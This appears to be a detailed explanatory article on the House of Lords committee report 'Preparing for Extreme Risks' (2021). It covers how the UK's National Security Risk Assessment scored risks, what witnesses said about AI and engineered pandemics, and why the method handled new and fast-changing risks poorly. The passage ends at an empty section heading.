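# AI, engineered pandemics and other technological risks in the Lords report "Preparing for Extreme Risks"

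## The Lords inquiry and how the UK assessed national risks in 2021

*Preparing for Extreme Risks: Building a Resilient Society* is a December 3, 2021 report by a select committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. The Lords appointed the committee to investigate how the British government identifies the gravest dangers to the country and plans for them. The committee concluded that the UK's risk management system was deficient and too inflexible, and that the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) at its centre was less rigorous than its reputation suggested.

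The committee took evidence on artificial intelligence (AI) as one of its case studies, alongside biosecurity, infrastructure and the nuclear, oil and gas industries. None of the 59 numbered conclusions and recommendations at the end of the report mentions AI. In them, the committee did cite the threat from "Level 4 biolabs", which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a reason for international agreements, and it told the government to renew its 2018 Biological Security Strategy. The nearest equivalent for AI is a sentence in the summary about the malicious use of "technologies which could be used for good or ill". The House of Lords press notice, *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, mentions technological advances, bioterror (the deliberate release of a biological agent) and bio-error (a mistake in biological science that endangers people), but not AI.

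The absence of AI from the 59 items shows that the committee did not ask the government for any action specific to AI. It is not evidence that the members thought the danger small. Most of the items concern procedure, such as who assesses risks, how often, who may see the results and who checks the plans. Cyber attack and severe space weather are also missing from the items, though the committee discussed both in the body of the report. The committee's membership also suggests that it did not think the danger from AI small.

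### The committee and its evidence

The astronomer Martin Rees, Lord Rees of Ludlow, proposed the inquiry on 13 July 2020 to the peers who were choosing subjects for one-year investigations, in a hearing transcribed in *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (House of Lords, 2020). He argued that Covid-19 had shown how badly the government could misjudge a rare catastrophe, since its public risk register had put the deaths from a new virus at up to 100. Other rare catastrophes, he said, were getting too little attention because none had yet happened on that scale. He said that multiplying their likelihood by their consequences, as an insurer does to set a premium, gave a sum in the billions or tens of billions, and he called current spending "peanuts" in comparison. He listed breakdowns of the electric grid, cyberattacks, bio-error, bioterror and large releases of radiation, but not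 AI. Earl Howe, a member of the panel, urged him to keep the inquiry away from the handling of Covid-19, which other bodies would examine, and Lord Rees agreed.

The House appointed the committee on 15 October 2020 to consider risk assessment and planning "in the context of disruptive national hazards". Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom chaired it, with eleven other members. The House of Lords' *Lords Committee to consider hazardous risks to the United Kingdom* (2020), the appointment notice, gives flooding, heatwaves and global pandemics as examples of such hazards and lists "emerging and unknown risks" among the committee's likely topics. Lord Clement-Jones, a member, told the House in a January 2023 debate, recorded as the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), that he had joined hoping to grapple with extreme and existential risks, "particularly those arising from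 new technologies such as artificial intelligence".

Three of the committee's twelve members declared links to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, which describes Lord Rees as its founder. He declared his involvement in relevant research there, and Lord Browne of Ladyton and Lord Triesman were visiting researchers. CSER's executive director and its academic programme manager both gave oral evidence, and a team led by Shahar Avin wrote a submission on how to define and classify extreme risks. Lord Willetts declared a directorship at the cyber security company Darktrace and a plan to set up a venture capital fund whose fields would include synthetic biology. A sceptical reader might suspect a committee with these interests of overrating exotic dangers. The members' links also make the absence of AI from the conclusions harder to explain, since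 unfamiliarity with the subject can hardly be the reason.

Between 25 November 2020 and 23 June 2021, the committee questioned 85 witnesses in 29 sessions. It also received 99 written submissions in response to its call for evidence of 23 December 2020. It heard first from central government and former chief scientific advisers, then from specialists for its case studies, including experts on AI and biosecurity. Insurers, military officers, charities and local emergency planners followed. The last sessions included the minister responsible, Penny Mordaunt, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance. None of the twelve questions in the call for evidence named AI or biotechnology, though one asked which risks the NSRA's entry criteria excluded and how this affected long-term resilience. Like other committees set up for one-off inquiries, this one was temporary. It ceased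 to exist on the day it published its report, according to the page for the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee*, so it could not pursue the answers afterwards.

### Extreme risks, hazards and threats

The House of Lords committee found no single accepted definition of extreme risk and wrote its own. The report defines an extreme risk as a high-impact event that would cause widespread damage to many aspects of society and compromise the government's strategic objectives. The event may be global, national or regional, and could cause significant loss of life, loss of value or other substantial harm to society.

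The definition sets no minimum probability or death toll. It also does not require a threat to humanity's survival, so it covers risks much less severe than the existential risks that CSER studies. Although the definition uses the word "events", the committee explained just before it that extreme risks need not be sudden. They include chronic risks, which build slowly and may change the global system irreversibly, such as antimicrobial resistance (the spread of infections that drugs no longer cure) or the collapse of ice sheets. None of the examples of chronic risk comes from new technology, but a harm from AI could qualify whether it arrived as a single disaster or accumulated over years.

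British risk assessors also distinguish hazards from threats by whether anyone intends the harm. A flood is a hazard and a terrorist attack is a threat. The committee cited the government's 2008 risk register, which treats hazards as natural events without malicious intent. Its call for evidence used a wider definition that includes any civil emergency without malicious intent. The difference matters mainly for technology. The accidental escape of a pathogen from a laboratory is neither natural nor malicious, so it is a hazard only under the wider definition. If someone releases the same pathogen on purpose, it is a threat. The committee's formal remit covered only "hazards", but its members took evidence on both.

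### How a risk entered the NSRA

The NSRA was the government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the UK and its interests overseas. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, compiled it every two years. According to Lord Arbuthnot in the House of Lords (2023), the Secretariat's director, Roger Hargreaves, had told the committee that governments across the world regarded the NSRA as a gold standard. The edition in force during the inquiry dated from 2019. It covered about 130 risks and had two versions, one classified Official-Sensitive and the other Secret.

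A risk reached it by the following route, which the committee pieced together from oral evidence and from private correspondence with the Cabinet Office.

1. Each department scanned its own policy field for risks. The environment department, for example, looked for environmental ones.
2. The department wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk it found, after consulting its chief scientific adviser, outside experts, other departments, the intelligence community and industry.
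3. The Secretariat analysed the scenario and convened independent experts to challenge it.
4. The scenario went back to the department, which filled in a standard assessment template. The department's chief scientific adviser then reviewed the result.
5. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, other senior advisers and committees of officials and ministers reviewed the whole collection and signed it off.
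6. A lead government department took charge of planning for the risk, and its Secretary of State answered for the country's preparedness against it.

Everything after the second step depended on the scenario. The committee described it as a subjective judgement, somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one, meant for planning rather than prediction. HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020), the public version of the NSRA, defines it as the worst plausible form of a risk after officials discount highly unlikely variations. Under either definition, the most extreme form of a pandemic or a technological accident was not scored.

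Each scenario then received a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact. The committee reported that each extra point on either scale meant a tenfold increase, so a risk with a likelihood of 5 was ten thousand times as probable as one with a likelihood of 1. The assessment covered the next two years, a period the committee criticised as too short.

HM Government's public register describes the likelihood scale somewhat differently. Each column of its chart represents a likelihood about five times that of the one before, so the top of the scale is only 625 times as likely as the bottom. To be included, a risk had to be one that could plausibly occur within two years, but the chart shows the likelihood of the scenario occurring in the next year. The committee may have been describing the classified document, and the register a simplified public version. Neither publication explains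 the discrepancy.

For accidents and natural events, departments estimated likelihood from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious acts, assessors weighed possible attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then combined the three into one percentage so that both kinds of risk could go on the same chart. The impact rating combined scores on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The register gives indicative figures for money and deaths to show the scale.

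| Impact level | Economic cost | Deaths in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| E (highest) | more than £10 billion | more than 1,000 |
| D | £1 billion to £10 billion | about 201 to 1,000 |
| C | £100 million to £1 billion | about 41 to 200 |
| B | £10 million to £100 million | about 9 to 40 |
| A (lowest) | less than £10 million | about 1 to 8 |

The scale rises in tenfold steps for money but only about fivefold steps for deaths, and the top band has no upper limit. Officials warned against treating the figures as strict criteria. But judged by deaths alone, a disaster that killed 1,001 people would be in the same band as Covid-19, which had killed more than 140,000 people in the UK by the time the report came out, according to Lord Arbuthnot in the House of Lords press notice. A scale like this can distinguish a bad flood from a worse one, but it groups very bad events with the extreme ones that the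 committee had set out to study.

The Secretariat helped departments to prepare and played what Hargreaves called a "refereeing role", but it had no power to formally audit their plans. In June 2021 the Prime Minister announced an Office for Science and Technology Strategy, whose work would include horizon scanning, the systematic search for coming threats and opportunities. The House of Lords committee noted that there were no plans for this work to inform the NSRA. A danger from AI would therefore have entered the NSRA only if a department recognised it as part of its own field.

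The report cannot show whether any department had done so. The government gave the committee access to the Official-Sensitive version of the NSRA, and members used it to check their conclusions but did not discuss its contents in print. They also held two private conversations with successive ministers about possible amendments to the document. They may have raised AI in those conversations, or found it already in the assessment, or neither. Readers cannot infer the NSRA's rating of AI from what the committee published.

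### The public register of December 2020

The National Risk Register is the best public substitute for the NSRA. The government published it on 18 December 2020, five days before the committee called for evidence. It condensed the NSRA's risks into 38 numbered categories, partly to make the document easier to use and partly because some of the risks were sensitive. Each category's position on the chart is an average of the risks inside it.

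AI is not among the 38 risks. A sentence in a short passage on long-term trends names AI and quantum technologies as developments that will change how the economy functions and how people work. The officials wrote that much of the change may be beneficial, but that "we must all remain aware of these changes" and work through the implications for people and businesses. They said they had not assessed the likelihood or impact of any of the trends. The summaries on cyber attack and disinformation do not mention AI, though it could plausibly help an attacker in both fields. The register first included risks from advances in AI in its next edition, according to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*.

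Officials could class a danger as a trend and still put it on the chart. They did this with antimicrobial resistance, which appears in the same passage as AI and which they first scored as a risk in its own right in 2020. They could have scored some harm from AI in the same way if they had written a scenario for it. They published no such score, perhaps because they had no scenario, or because they had one and thought it too sensitive or too minor to show.

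On the chart, officials grouped biological attacks with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones and divided the group into smaller, medium and larger attacks. For the largest, they mentioned "the widespread dispersal of a biological agent", and they listed widespread infection among the possible effects. They noted that no larger-scale attack of this kind had ever happened in the UK and judged that terrorists there were more likely to use knives, vehicles or improvised explosives. Their two biological precedents were the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people, and a foiled 2018 plot in Cologne to make the poison ricin. Neither agent spreads readily from person to person, so the cases don't resemble an engineered pandemic.

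Pandemics form a separate category, under human and animal health. A deliberately released contagious pathogen would therefore have the cause of one entry and the consequences of another. The chart shows only averages for mixed groups, so readers cannot tell from it how likely or how damaging officials judged a biological attack to be.

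## What witnesses said about AI and engineered pandemics, and what the report used

Less than four weeks after the government published its risk register, the committee asked a panel on technology which risks the national assessment had missed. Three weeks later it questioned three biosecurity specialists. Another biosecurity researcher, Piers Millett, had appeared at a general session on risk in December 2020. The biosecurity witnesses pointed to a failing government policy that the committee could try to fix, while the technology panel mostly offered arguments about how to think about risk.

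### The technology panel

The session of 13 January 2021, which served as the AI case study, was only partly about AI. The House of Lords' *What are the most significant technological risks facing society*, the notice for the meeting, listed emerging technologies and society's growing dependence on them as its topics. The transcript, the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), records four witnesses: Simon Beard, academic programme manager at CSER; Stephen Cave, director of another Cambridge institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence; Caroline Gorski, who ran R2 Data Labs at the engine maker Rolls-Royce; and John Thornhill, innovation editor of the *Financial Times*. They spent much of their time on cyber attack, disinformation and the public's understanding of technology.

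All four witnesses on the panel were mainly interested in what people would do with AI and how it would worsen existing dangers. None of them described an AI system escaping human control or argued that AI might cause a catastrophe by itself. Thornhill came closest. He said that experts disagreed widely about existential risk from AI, and he placed the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at opposite ends of the range, but he didn't take a side.

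Cave made the most developed argument, which was that AI is a general technology like steam or electricity and so is poorly suited to a risk chart beside flooding. He asked the peers to imagine a committee studying the steam engine 200 years earlier. If its members had looked only at the machine, they might have made rules to stop engines exploding and missed the industrialisation of warfare, the growth of cities and the rise of communism and fascism. He thought the government was making the same mistake by singling out cyber attack and disinformation as its digital risks. He also thought it was mixing causes of harm, such as a cyber attack, with outcomes, such as a flooded country.

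He proposed starting instead from a small number of outcomes that the country wants to avoid, such as civil unrest or the collapse of critical infrastructure, and asking how AI might make each more likely. For example, he told the House of Lords committee that organisations that use AI to automate health care or the energy grid may make those systems more complex and harder to oversee. Speaking a week after the attack on the US Capitol, he also asked the peers to imagine the same political climate after driverless lorries had put a few million truck drivers out of work.

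This approach suits the harms Cave had in mind, because each contributes to an outcome that officials already fear. It would be less useful for a danger from AI that nobody had yet connected to a listed outcome. It could also make it unclear who is responsible. Cave thought it crucial that one department be responsible for each risk, though he said this encouraged departments to work in isolation. He suggested that departments with digital expertise should advise all the others, and he thought the Cabinet Office already had enough authority to coordinate them.

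Thornhill worried about technologies being combined. He imagined swarms of drones with facial recognition attacking cities, and quantum computers helping someone to hack the port of Dover. He had experimented with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and expected such systems to multiply disinformation. He ranked cyber attack first among the dangers of depending on technology. When Lord Arbuthnot asked whether the government was ready for one, Thornhill said he had "absolutely no idea". He wondered whether science-fiction writers might foresee combinations of technologies better than policy analysts. The committee later heard from the novelists Robert Harris, Adrian Tchaikovsky and Peter F. Hamilton, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that indexes parliamentary papers.

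Lord Rees asked whether AI would set off an arms race between cyber attackers and defenders. Beard replied that one had been under way for 30 or 40 years and that both sides were already using AI. But he said AI could increasingly exploit people, usually the weakest point in any defence, by deceiving them or finding out things about them that they thought were private. He was the only witness to say much about timing. He said technological risks needed action now, although they would not reach their full extent for years. He told the House of Lords committee that CSER had studied how the Ministry of Defence assessed new technologies. The ministry assessed them when it bought them, but only under current conditions, without considering how they would interact with whatever existed 10, 20 or 30 years later.

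Gorski declined to discuss cyber security in public and spoke instead about the Aletheia Framework, a set of checks for industrial AI that Rolls-Royce had published the month before. The company developed it after building AI to inspect engine components, because it needed to know that the AI was at least as reliable as a human inspector. Gorski distinguished three properties that people often confuse. An AI system is fair if its results do not reinforce existing prejudice. It is trustworthy if it behaves as its developers expect throughout its life, without its outputs drifting as it learns. Safety concerns the harm its results may do to people, including psychological and political harm. An entirely trustworthy system can therefore still reliably do something appalling. She thought that public debate had concentrated on fairness and was not yet mature enough to deal with safety, but needed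 to become so quickly.

Lord Mair asked each witness on the panel for a single recommendation. Gorski wanted more voices in the debate about AI, especially from industries where failures kill people. Cave repeated that officials should separate causes from outcomes. Beard wanted engineers to treat safety as part of their job, and Thornhill wanted ordinary citizens to join national emergency exercises like Sweden's. None of them asked for an AI regulator, tests of AI systems or an entry on AI in the NSRA. Thornhill had earlier mentioned an American debate about an agency that would approve algorithms for sensitive uses such as health care and sentencing, but he said the main effort should go into rethinking existing institutions.

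The witnesses also differed over how much Britain could do by itself. Gorski thought countries could not solve AI risk individually. Cave told the committee that most of the necessary work was domestic, such as preparing workers for economic disruption, though international standards for "responsible AI" would help a great deal. Thornhill agreed that cooperation was desirable, and added that his readers told him multilateralism was dead whenever he called for new international institutions.

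These answers indicate what four well-informed people thought worth telling Parliament in early 2021, but they are weak evidence of how large the danger is. None of the four estimated a probability or gave a date for any future harm from AI, and they were invited to discuss technology in general, which shaped what they chose to talk about. Beard also warned against overconfidence, saying that educating the public about AI was like trying to teach everyone quantum mechanics in 1930, when the physicists themselves did not yet understand it.

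### The Biological Security Strategy and its failures

The biosecurity witnesses had a published government policy to criticise, the UK's Biological Security Strategy of 2018, which covered natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks. According to the House of Lords report, a board of senior officials from across government was to be responsible for the shared commitments and report, through the Security Minister, to a subcommittee of the National Security Council. The government disbanded the subcommittee in July 2019, a year after the strategy came out. Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy later found "a striking absence of strategic leadership" in biosecurity.

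The House of Lords' *Is the UK’s Biological Security Strategy fit for purpose* (2021) is the notice for the session of 3 February, and the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) records how three witnesses answered that question. Cassidy Nelson came from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's long-term prospects. Opi Outhwaite taught law at St Mary's University. Catherine Rhodes ran CSER and worked on the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College, Cambridge (BioRISC). All three found merit in the strategy's aims but said that the government had failed to carry them out.

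Nelson said that the strategy promised ministerial oversight of dual-use research, meaning research with beneficial purposes that others could use to cause harm, but that as far as she knew no minister had ever been given the job. Rhodes said that an American biodefence strategy from about the same time devoted around a third of its length to implementation, while the British one had a single page on who would govern it. Lord Browne added that the officials' board had apparently met twice in two years and that the subcommittee never seemed to have received a report from it. Outhwaite thought Covid-19 showed the consequences. Biosecurity normally begins by keeping a disease out, because containing it afterwards is expensive and eradicating it may be impossible, but Britain had worked in reverse and was only then introducing border controls.

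At the technology session, Beard told the House of Lords committee that the strategy was meant to build defences, such as stocks of protective equipment and better laboratories, that would work against many biological threats. But he said policy followed the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which split biological dangers into separate risks and put pandemic influenza above the rest.

Millett, who was Nelson's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, said the most about deliberate attack. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) from 2 December, he ranked a sophisticated biological attack as the least likely of the biological events he described, but argued that its consequences were too large for the government to dismiss it as unlikely. He said Britain was better prepared for natural outbreaks than for accidents or attacks, and better prepared for traditional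 dangers than for the misuse of advanced biotechnology. Laboratory accidents had already happened in Britain. Foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a laboratory there in 2007, and the world's last case of smallpox also came from a British laboratory escape.

He blamed a loss of people and money. The Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence had both lost key experts that year, and a Ministry of Defence programme that worked with foreign partners to reduce biological threats had had its budget cut dramatically. He also gave the House of Lords committee an example of misplaced confidence. In 2019, months before the pandemic began, the UK told the World Health Organization that it had 93% of the capacity it needed under the international health regulations, which set out how countries should detect and respond to outbreaks. The 93% figure was the government's own rating. The example is a good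 reason to distrust such ratings, but it is weak evidence about readiness for an engineered pathogen in particular.

Nelson said biological threats could have effects of the same order as nuclear weapons, and Millett wanted the government to take biological weapons about as seriously as nuclear ones. Neither put a number on the chance of an attack. They worked at the same institute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be. Millett reported that some of the government's traditional advisers doubted anyone would ever use biology as a weapon. None of those advisers appeared beside him or at the February session, so the committee did not hear their case at either. The complaints about governance are easier to trust, because they concern meetings, posts and budgets that Parliament could check.

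### Who should oversee dangerous research

Nelson told the House of Lords committee that no country controlled dual-use technology as well as it could. In Britain, companies that made synthetic DNA screened orders only voluntarily. Scientific journals had no clear guidance on judging a paper's risks, and debate usually began after publication, when it was too late. She wanted oversight at every stage, beginning with the decision to fund a project. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, would need to be able to assess the risks of the work it paid for, and a minister would have to be responsible for the system.

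Lord Willetts, who sat on that funder's board, recalled that when he was science minister, American officials had objected to how much British biologists could publish. They compared it to publishing nuclear physics in the 1930s. He said the FBI had built expertise in synthetic biology and encouraged scientists to report colleagues who worried them. Nelson wanted a British equivalent, and Millett had also suggested a liaison officer between scientists and the security services.

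Lord Rees doubted that any of this could work, since one or two people could cause a catastrophe. He feared that enforcing global rules on biology would prove as hopeless as enforcing drug or tax laws. Rhodes agreed that it would be difficult, because traditional export controls cover equipment and materials, while biology has become an information science and data crosses borders easily. Scientists also have good public health reasons for sharing the genetic sequences of pathogens openly. Nelson replied that controls do not need to stop everyone. If they make enough of the necessary steps difficult, far fewer people will be able to complete all of them. That answers the charge of hopelessness fairly well, but it doesn't address Lord Rees's worry about one or two exceptionally able people.

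The witnesses were more certain about institutions. Nelson wanted a single body to assess and prepare for all biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. She doubted that the public health agency then being set up could do this, because its main job would be responding to outbreaks. Millett had asked the House of Lords committee for much the same thing. Both also proposed a biosecurity leadership council to connect government with scientists and industry, modelled on an existing council for synthetic biology. Lord Willetts asked whether the existing council could take on the work. Rhodes thought its field was too narrow because advances in other technologies, including nanotechnology, could also be relevant to biological weapons.

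Witnesses at the three sessions discussed AI and engineered pandemics as separate subjects, and none discussed whether AI might help someone create a pathogen. Thornhill said that AI would amplify other technologies, but he was talking about the difficulty of forecasting.

### The written submissions

Several researchers who study extreme risks also wrote to the committee. The main submission from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) exists under two sets of names. *Written evidence (RSK0063)* has five authors, including Avin, Sundaram, Jess Whittlestone and Tom Hobson. *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee*, in Cambridge's online repository, lists only Whittlestone and Hobson. The openings match, and CSER described its researchers' evidence as one "unified" submission, so these are almost certainly the same document. Counting them as two sources would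 exaggerate the support for their argument.

Whittlestone and Hobson say in their summary that assessors should treat extreme risks as products of a political, technological and environmental setting, and should consider how those risks relate to global justice. They also discuss Britain's part in governing such risks internationally, which the committee had not asked about. The summary does not mention AI or biotechnology.

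In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, called Britain's planning for extreme risks deficient in several key areas. He attached a breakdown of the chance of existential risk over the next 100 years, which came nearer to supplying the numbers that the oral witnesses had left out. Any such breakdown rests largely on judgement, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Sam Hilton, a CSER research affiliate, drew on twelve interviews with civil servants and concluded that the NSRA did too little to explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

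Much of this evidence came from people at two research centres. Beard, Rhodes and Hilton had posts at CSER, and Nelson, Millett and Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Researchers at both centres were unusually knowledgeable about extreme risk, but they were also likely to tell a committee that it was important.

### What the committee used

In the report's second paragraph, the House of Lords committee warned that the technologies needed to engineer a biological weapon were "rapidly progressing", and that this raised the threat from anyone who wished to imitate the chaos of Covid-19. The committee took the quoted words from Nelson, who had used them about synthetic biology and other disciplines while arguing that the government had to understand the risks before it could decide how to govern them. The committee left that argument out of the paragraph.

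The committee also included a box on biology, "Biological security, bioterror and bio-error", as one of the report's eleven. There the members noted that oversight of dual-use research was limited. Nelson had described several specific controls, but they proposed none. Elsewhere they found that the government had not fully implemented the 2018 strategy, told it to renew the strategy and called for global disease surveillance. Surveillance would help against any new infection, whatever its origin, but it would not prevent someone from making an engineered pathogen and would help against one only after the disease had begun to spread.

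The House of Lords report has no box on AI, but it has one of about three pages on severe space weather, although its recommendations mention neither. The committee listed AI among its case studies and also named it in a sentence about international efforts. The footnote to that sentence credits Millett at question 44, which came from the technology session, where Millett was not a witness. The question was how far Britain could act alone, and Cave answered by asking for international standards on AI, so the footnote probably has the right number and the wrong name. The error does not affect any conclusion, but a reader who follows the reference will look for an AI argument in a biosecurity expert's testimony.

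The transcripts suggest why the report treated engineered pandemics and AI so differently. Nelson, Outhwaite and Rhodes pointed to a strategy that ministers had adopted and then neglected, so the committee could tell the government to carry it out. The technology panel offered no comparable AI policy to revive. Cave, its most detailed witness on AI, had advised against treating the technology as a separate risk, and members who agreed would have had little reason to write a recommendation about it. Members may also have thought one unnecessary because they favoured generalised resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from many kinds of shock, over plans for particular dangers.

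## Why the assessment method handled new and fast-changing risks badly

The committee preferred general resilience partly because it distrusted the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). Members thought officials could not score many risks accurately enough to decide which needed a plan, and that the method worked worst for dangers that were rare, new or changing quickly. They did not mention AI in these criticisms, although several apply well to it.

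### The two-year window

Roger Hargreaves of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat defended the NSRA's two-year window to the House of Lords committee at its first evidence session, on 25 November 2020. He said officials could describe a risk in more detail over a short period, because they became less certain of its direction the further ahead they looked. He also thought that if a danger suddenly looked more likely, planners could greatly improve the response to most emergencies within two years, and sometimes within months. Officials described longer trends in the text beside the scores, and left slow problems such as climate change mainly to the departments that made policy on them.

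Lord Rees replied that even a risk that stays the same from year to year can justify a long-term investment. Protective clothing might sit in a store for ten years before anyone needed it, and after the SARS and MERS outbreaks it would have been reasonable to expect a pandemic about once in 20 years. A chance of less than 5% a year looks small in a two-year assessment, but buying the clothing is sensible because it lasts much longer than that. He added that some risks, such as biological and cyber ones, were growing every year. Hargreaves agreed that it helped to think further ahead, and said the government already kept equipment for major floods on that basis.

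Much of this disagreement depends on how long preparation takes. In 2016 the government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found that its plans could not cope with a severe one. According to the House of Lords report, the government had not implemented central lessons from the exercise when Covid-19 arrived more than three years later. One participant said this was because the EU referendum and Brexit took priority, so the work itself may not have needed three years. But the delay is a reason to doubt that departments will finish such work in two years.

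Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, agreed with the critics. He appeared before the House of Lords committee on 23 June 2021, and the report quotes him as saying, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

A short window also makes it harder for a rare danger to enter the assessment. Hargreaves told the House of Lords committee that his unit excluded anything below a minimum likelihood, because it was not holding "a scriptwriting meeting for a Hollywood disaster movie". A large meteor strike was borderline. He thought academics were better placed than his unit to consider some of the more extreme possibilities.

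### Velocity

The window matters most when a risk is changing. In written evidence, researchers from a programme on digital identity systems at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, said that assessors had "a significant blind spot" if they failed to recognise how fast a risk could move from low to high likelihood. They called this speed the velocity of a risk and wanted officials to examine it as well as the risk itself. The House of Lords committee adopted the idea and applied it particularly to technological risks.

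The committee gave no figures, so the ones in this example are illustrative. Suppose two disasters each have a 0.1% chance of happening this year. The first disaster's chance stays the same, while the second's doubles every year, to 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and then 1.6%. The chance that the second disaster happens at least once in the five years is one minus the chance that it happens in none of them. That is 1 − (0.999 × 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.992 × 0.984), or about 3.1%.

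| Period | Constant risk | Risk that doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | about 0.2% | about 0.3% |
| Five years | about 0.5% | about 3.1% |

The two disasters look almost equally likely in a two-year assessment, but over five years the growing risk is six times as likely as the constant one. The growing risk's likelihood rises about tenfold between the two assessments, which is one full point on the NSRA's likelihood scale. Some of that rise comes from counting more years, since even the constant risk goes up two and a half times. But averaged per year, the growing risk is still about four times as high in the longer assessment.

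The example also assumes that officials know how fast the risk will grow. If the doubling stopped after the second year, the five-year figure would be about 0.9% instead of 3.1%. For a new technology, it may be impossible to tell which figure is right, and Hargreaves gave this kind of uncertainty as his reason for a short window.

Officials could rely less on such forecasts if they reassessed risks more often. Airmic, an association of insurance and risk managers, asked for more frequent updates, and the Institute of Risk Management wanted a "live" document. Gideon Henderson, chief scientific adviser at the environment department, agreed that officials should inspect risks continually, but he wanted to keep a regular deadline because it forces people to act. That is a good reason to keep fixed editions, but they need not be two years apart, since an annual deadline would also force people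 to act.

### Likelihood and impact scores

Officials could also misjudge the likelihood of a stable risk by a factor of ten. According to the House of Lords report, the uncertainty in a likelihood estimate can be at least that large, particularly for malicious acts, for which there is little statistical data. Each point on the scale meant a tenfold difference, so officials could not be sure that a risk they had scored 3 was more likely than one they had scored 2. The committee concluded that the chart of likelihood against impact might mislead its users and give them "a false sense of confidence".

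Vallance thought that putting malicious and non-malicious risks on one chart could skew planning and funding, because officials estimated their likelihood in different ways. He warned decision makers not to set priorities directly from the chart. Hargreaves had justified the single chart to the House of Lords committee on the grounds that local planners have to deal with both kinds of risk and need some way to compare them. A single chart makes that comparison easier, but it also makes a guess about terrorists' intentions look as reliable as an estimate based on flood records.

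As a partial remedy, the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter told the House of Lords committee that assessors should state their confidence in each judgement on a scale from low to high, as the government's scientific advisers already did in emergencies. The NSRA did describe the uncertainty in each assessment, but a planner who looked only at the chart could easily miss the description.

Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, objected to the impact scores too. He said officials averaged a risk's scores across several kinds of harm, and the result was not meaningful. For example, a hypothetical disaster that scored 5 for human welfare and 1 on each of the other six dimensions would have a simple average of about 1.6. He wanted officials to show each effect separately.

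### One scenario, and too much reliance on the past

Each risk had a single reasonable worst-case scenario. Beddington, Vallance and Sir Mark Walport, who held the post between them, all suggested using more than one. Spiegelhalter, who had worked on the government's analysis of volcanic ash, complained to the House of Lords committee of an "obsession with one scenario". He wanted officials to show the full range of possible impacts. About ten years earlier, he had helped write a government review that made similar points, and he said nobody seemed to have taken any notice.

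Covid-19 is the report's clearest example of how the method can fail. In the 2017 public risk register, officials separated pandemic influenza from emerging infectious diseases, a group that included new coronaviruses. They rated both 4 out of 5 for likelihood. They estimated that pandemic influenza might make up to half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. For an emerging disease, they expected several thousand people to have symptoms and up to 100 to die. According to the report, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths with Covid-19 listed as the cause by 18 November 2021, more than 1,600 times the maximum projected for an emerging disease.

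The committee quoted the figure of 100 near the start of its report but didn't mention the influenza range until much later. The comparison is a fair criticism of the scenario for emerging diseases, but it makes the government look less aware of pandemics in general than it was. It also provides little evidence about the effect of the two-year window, because the 2017 register estimated likelihood over five years, and officials had rated an emerging disease as fairly likely but underestimated how bad it could be.

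Officials had also rehearsed a worse outbreak. Exercise Alice, in 2016, simulated a large outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. Officials noted the need for clarity about quarantine and for instructions on protective equipment. The register published the following year still put the deaths at no more than 100. If officials had published several scenarios, they could have included both a small outbreak and a pandemic.

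The other case is the eruption of Eyjafjallajökull, an Icelandic volcano, in April 2010. Authorities closed 300 airports in 12 European countries between 15 and 21 April because they feared that ash would damage aircraft. The closures affected 7 million airline customers and cost the industry $1.7 billion. Neither the 2008 nor the 2010 risk register mentioned volcanoes. Beddington, the chief scientific adviser at the time, said nobody had thought about the risk from Iceland, although its volcanoes erupt often.

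The House of Lords committee blamed a dependence on historical data and discussed the Icelandic eruption as a possible "black swan", an event nearly impossible to foresee. The label fits poorly because Iceland is known for eruptions. Historical data existed, but officials had not connected it with Britain, which had no direct experience of such a disruption. The committee added that the 2020 register still dealt mainly with Icelandic volcanoes, which suggests that officials had learned about the last eruption but had not looked much further.

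A short window does not explain this failure either. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Westminster Hall debates in the Commons on 15th Sep 2011* (2011), the chair of a Commons select committee described the national risk assessment as covering emergencies over the next five years, so a five-year window would have been a return to earlier practice. The arguments for a longer window are good, but the report's two cases do not support them.

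Lord O'Shaughnessy asked Hargreaves how the process dealt with risks that had no recent precedent, and gave AI as an example. Hargreaves told the House of Lords committee that not all of the roughly 130 scenarios had happened before. He said officials also used trends, academic advice and horizon scanning so that they were not "fighting the last war". But he acknowledged "probably a tendency to think about what has happened before". He did not say whether any scenario involved AI.

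### The proposed replacement

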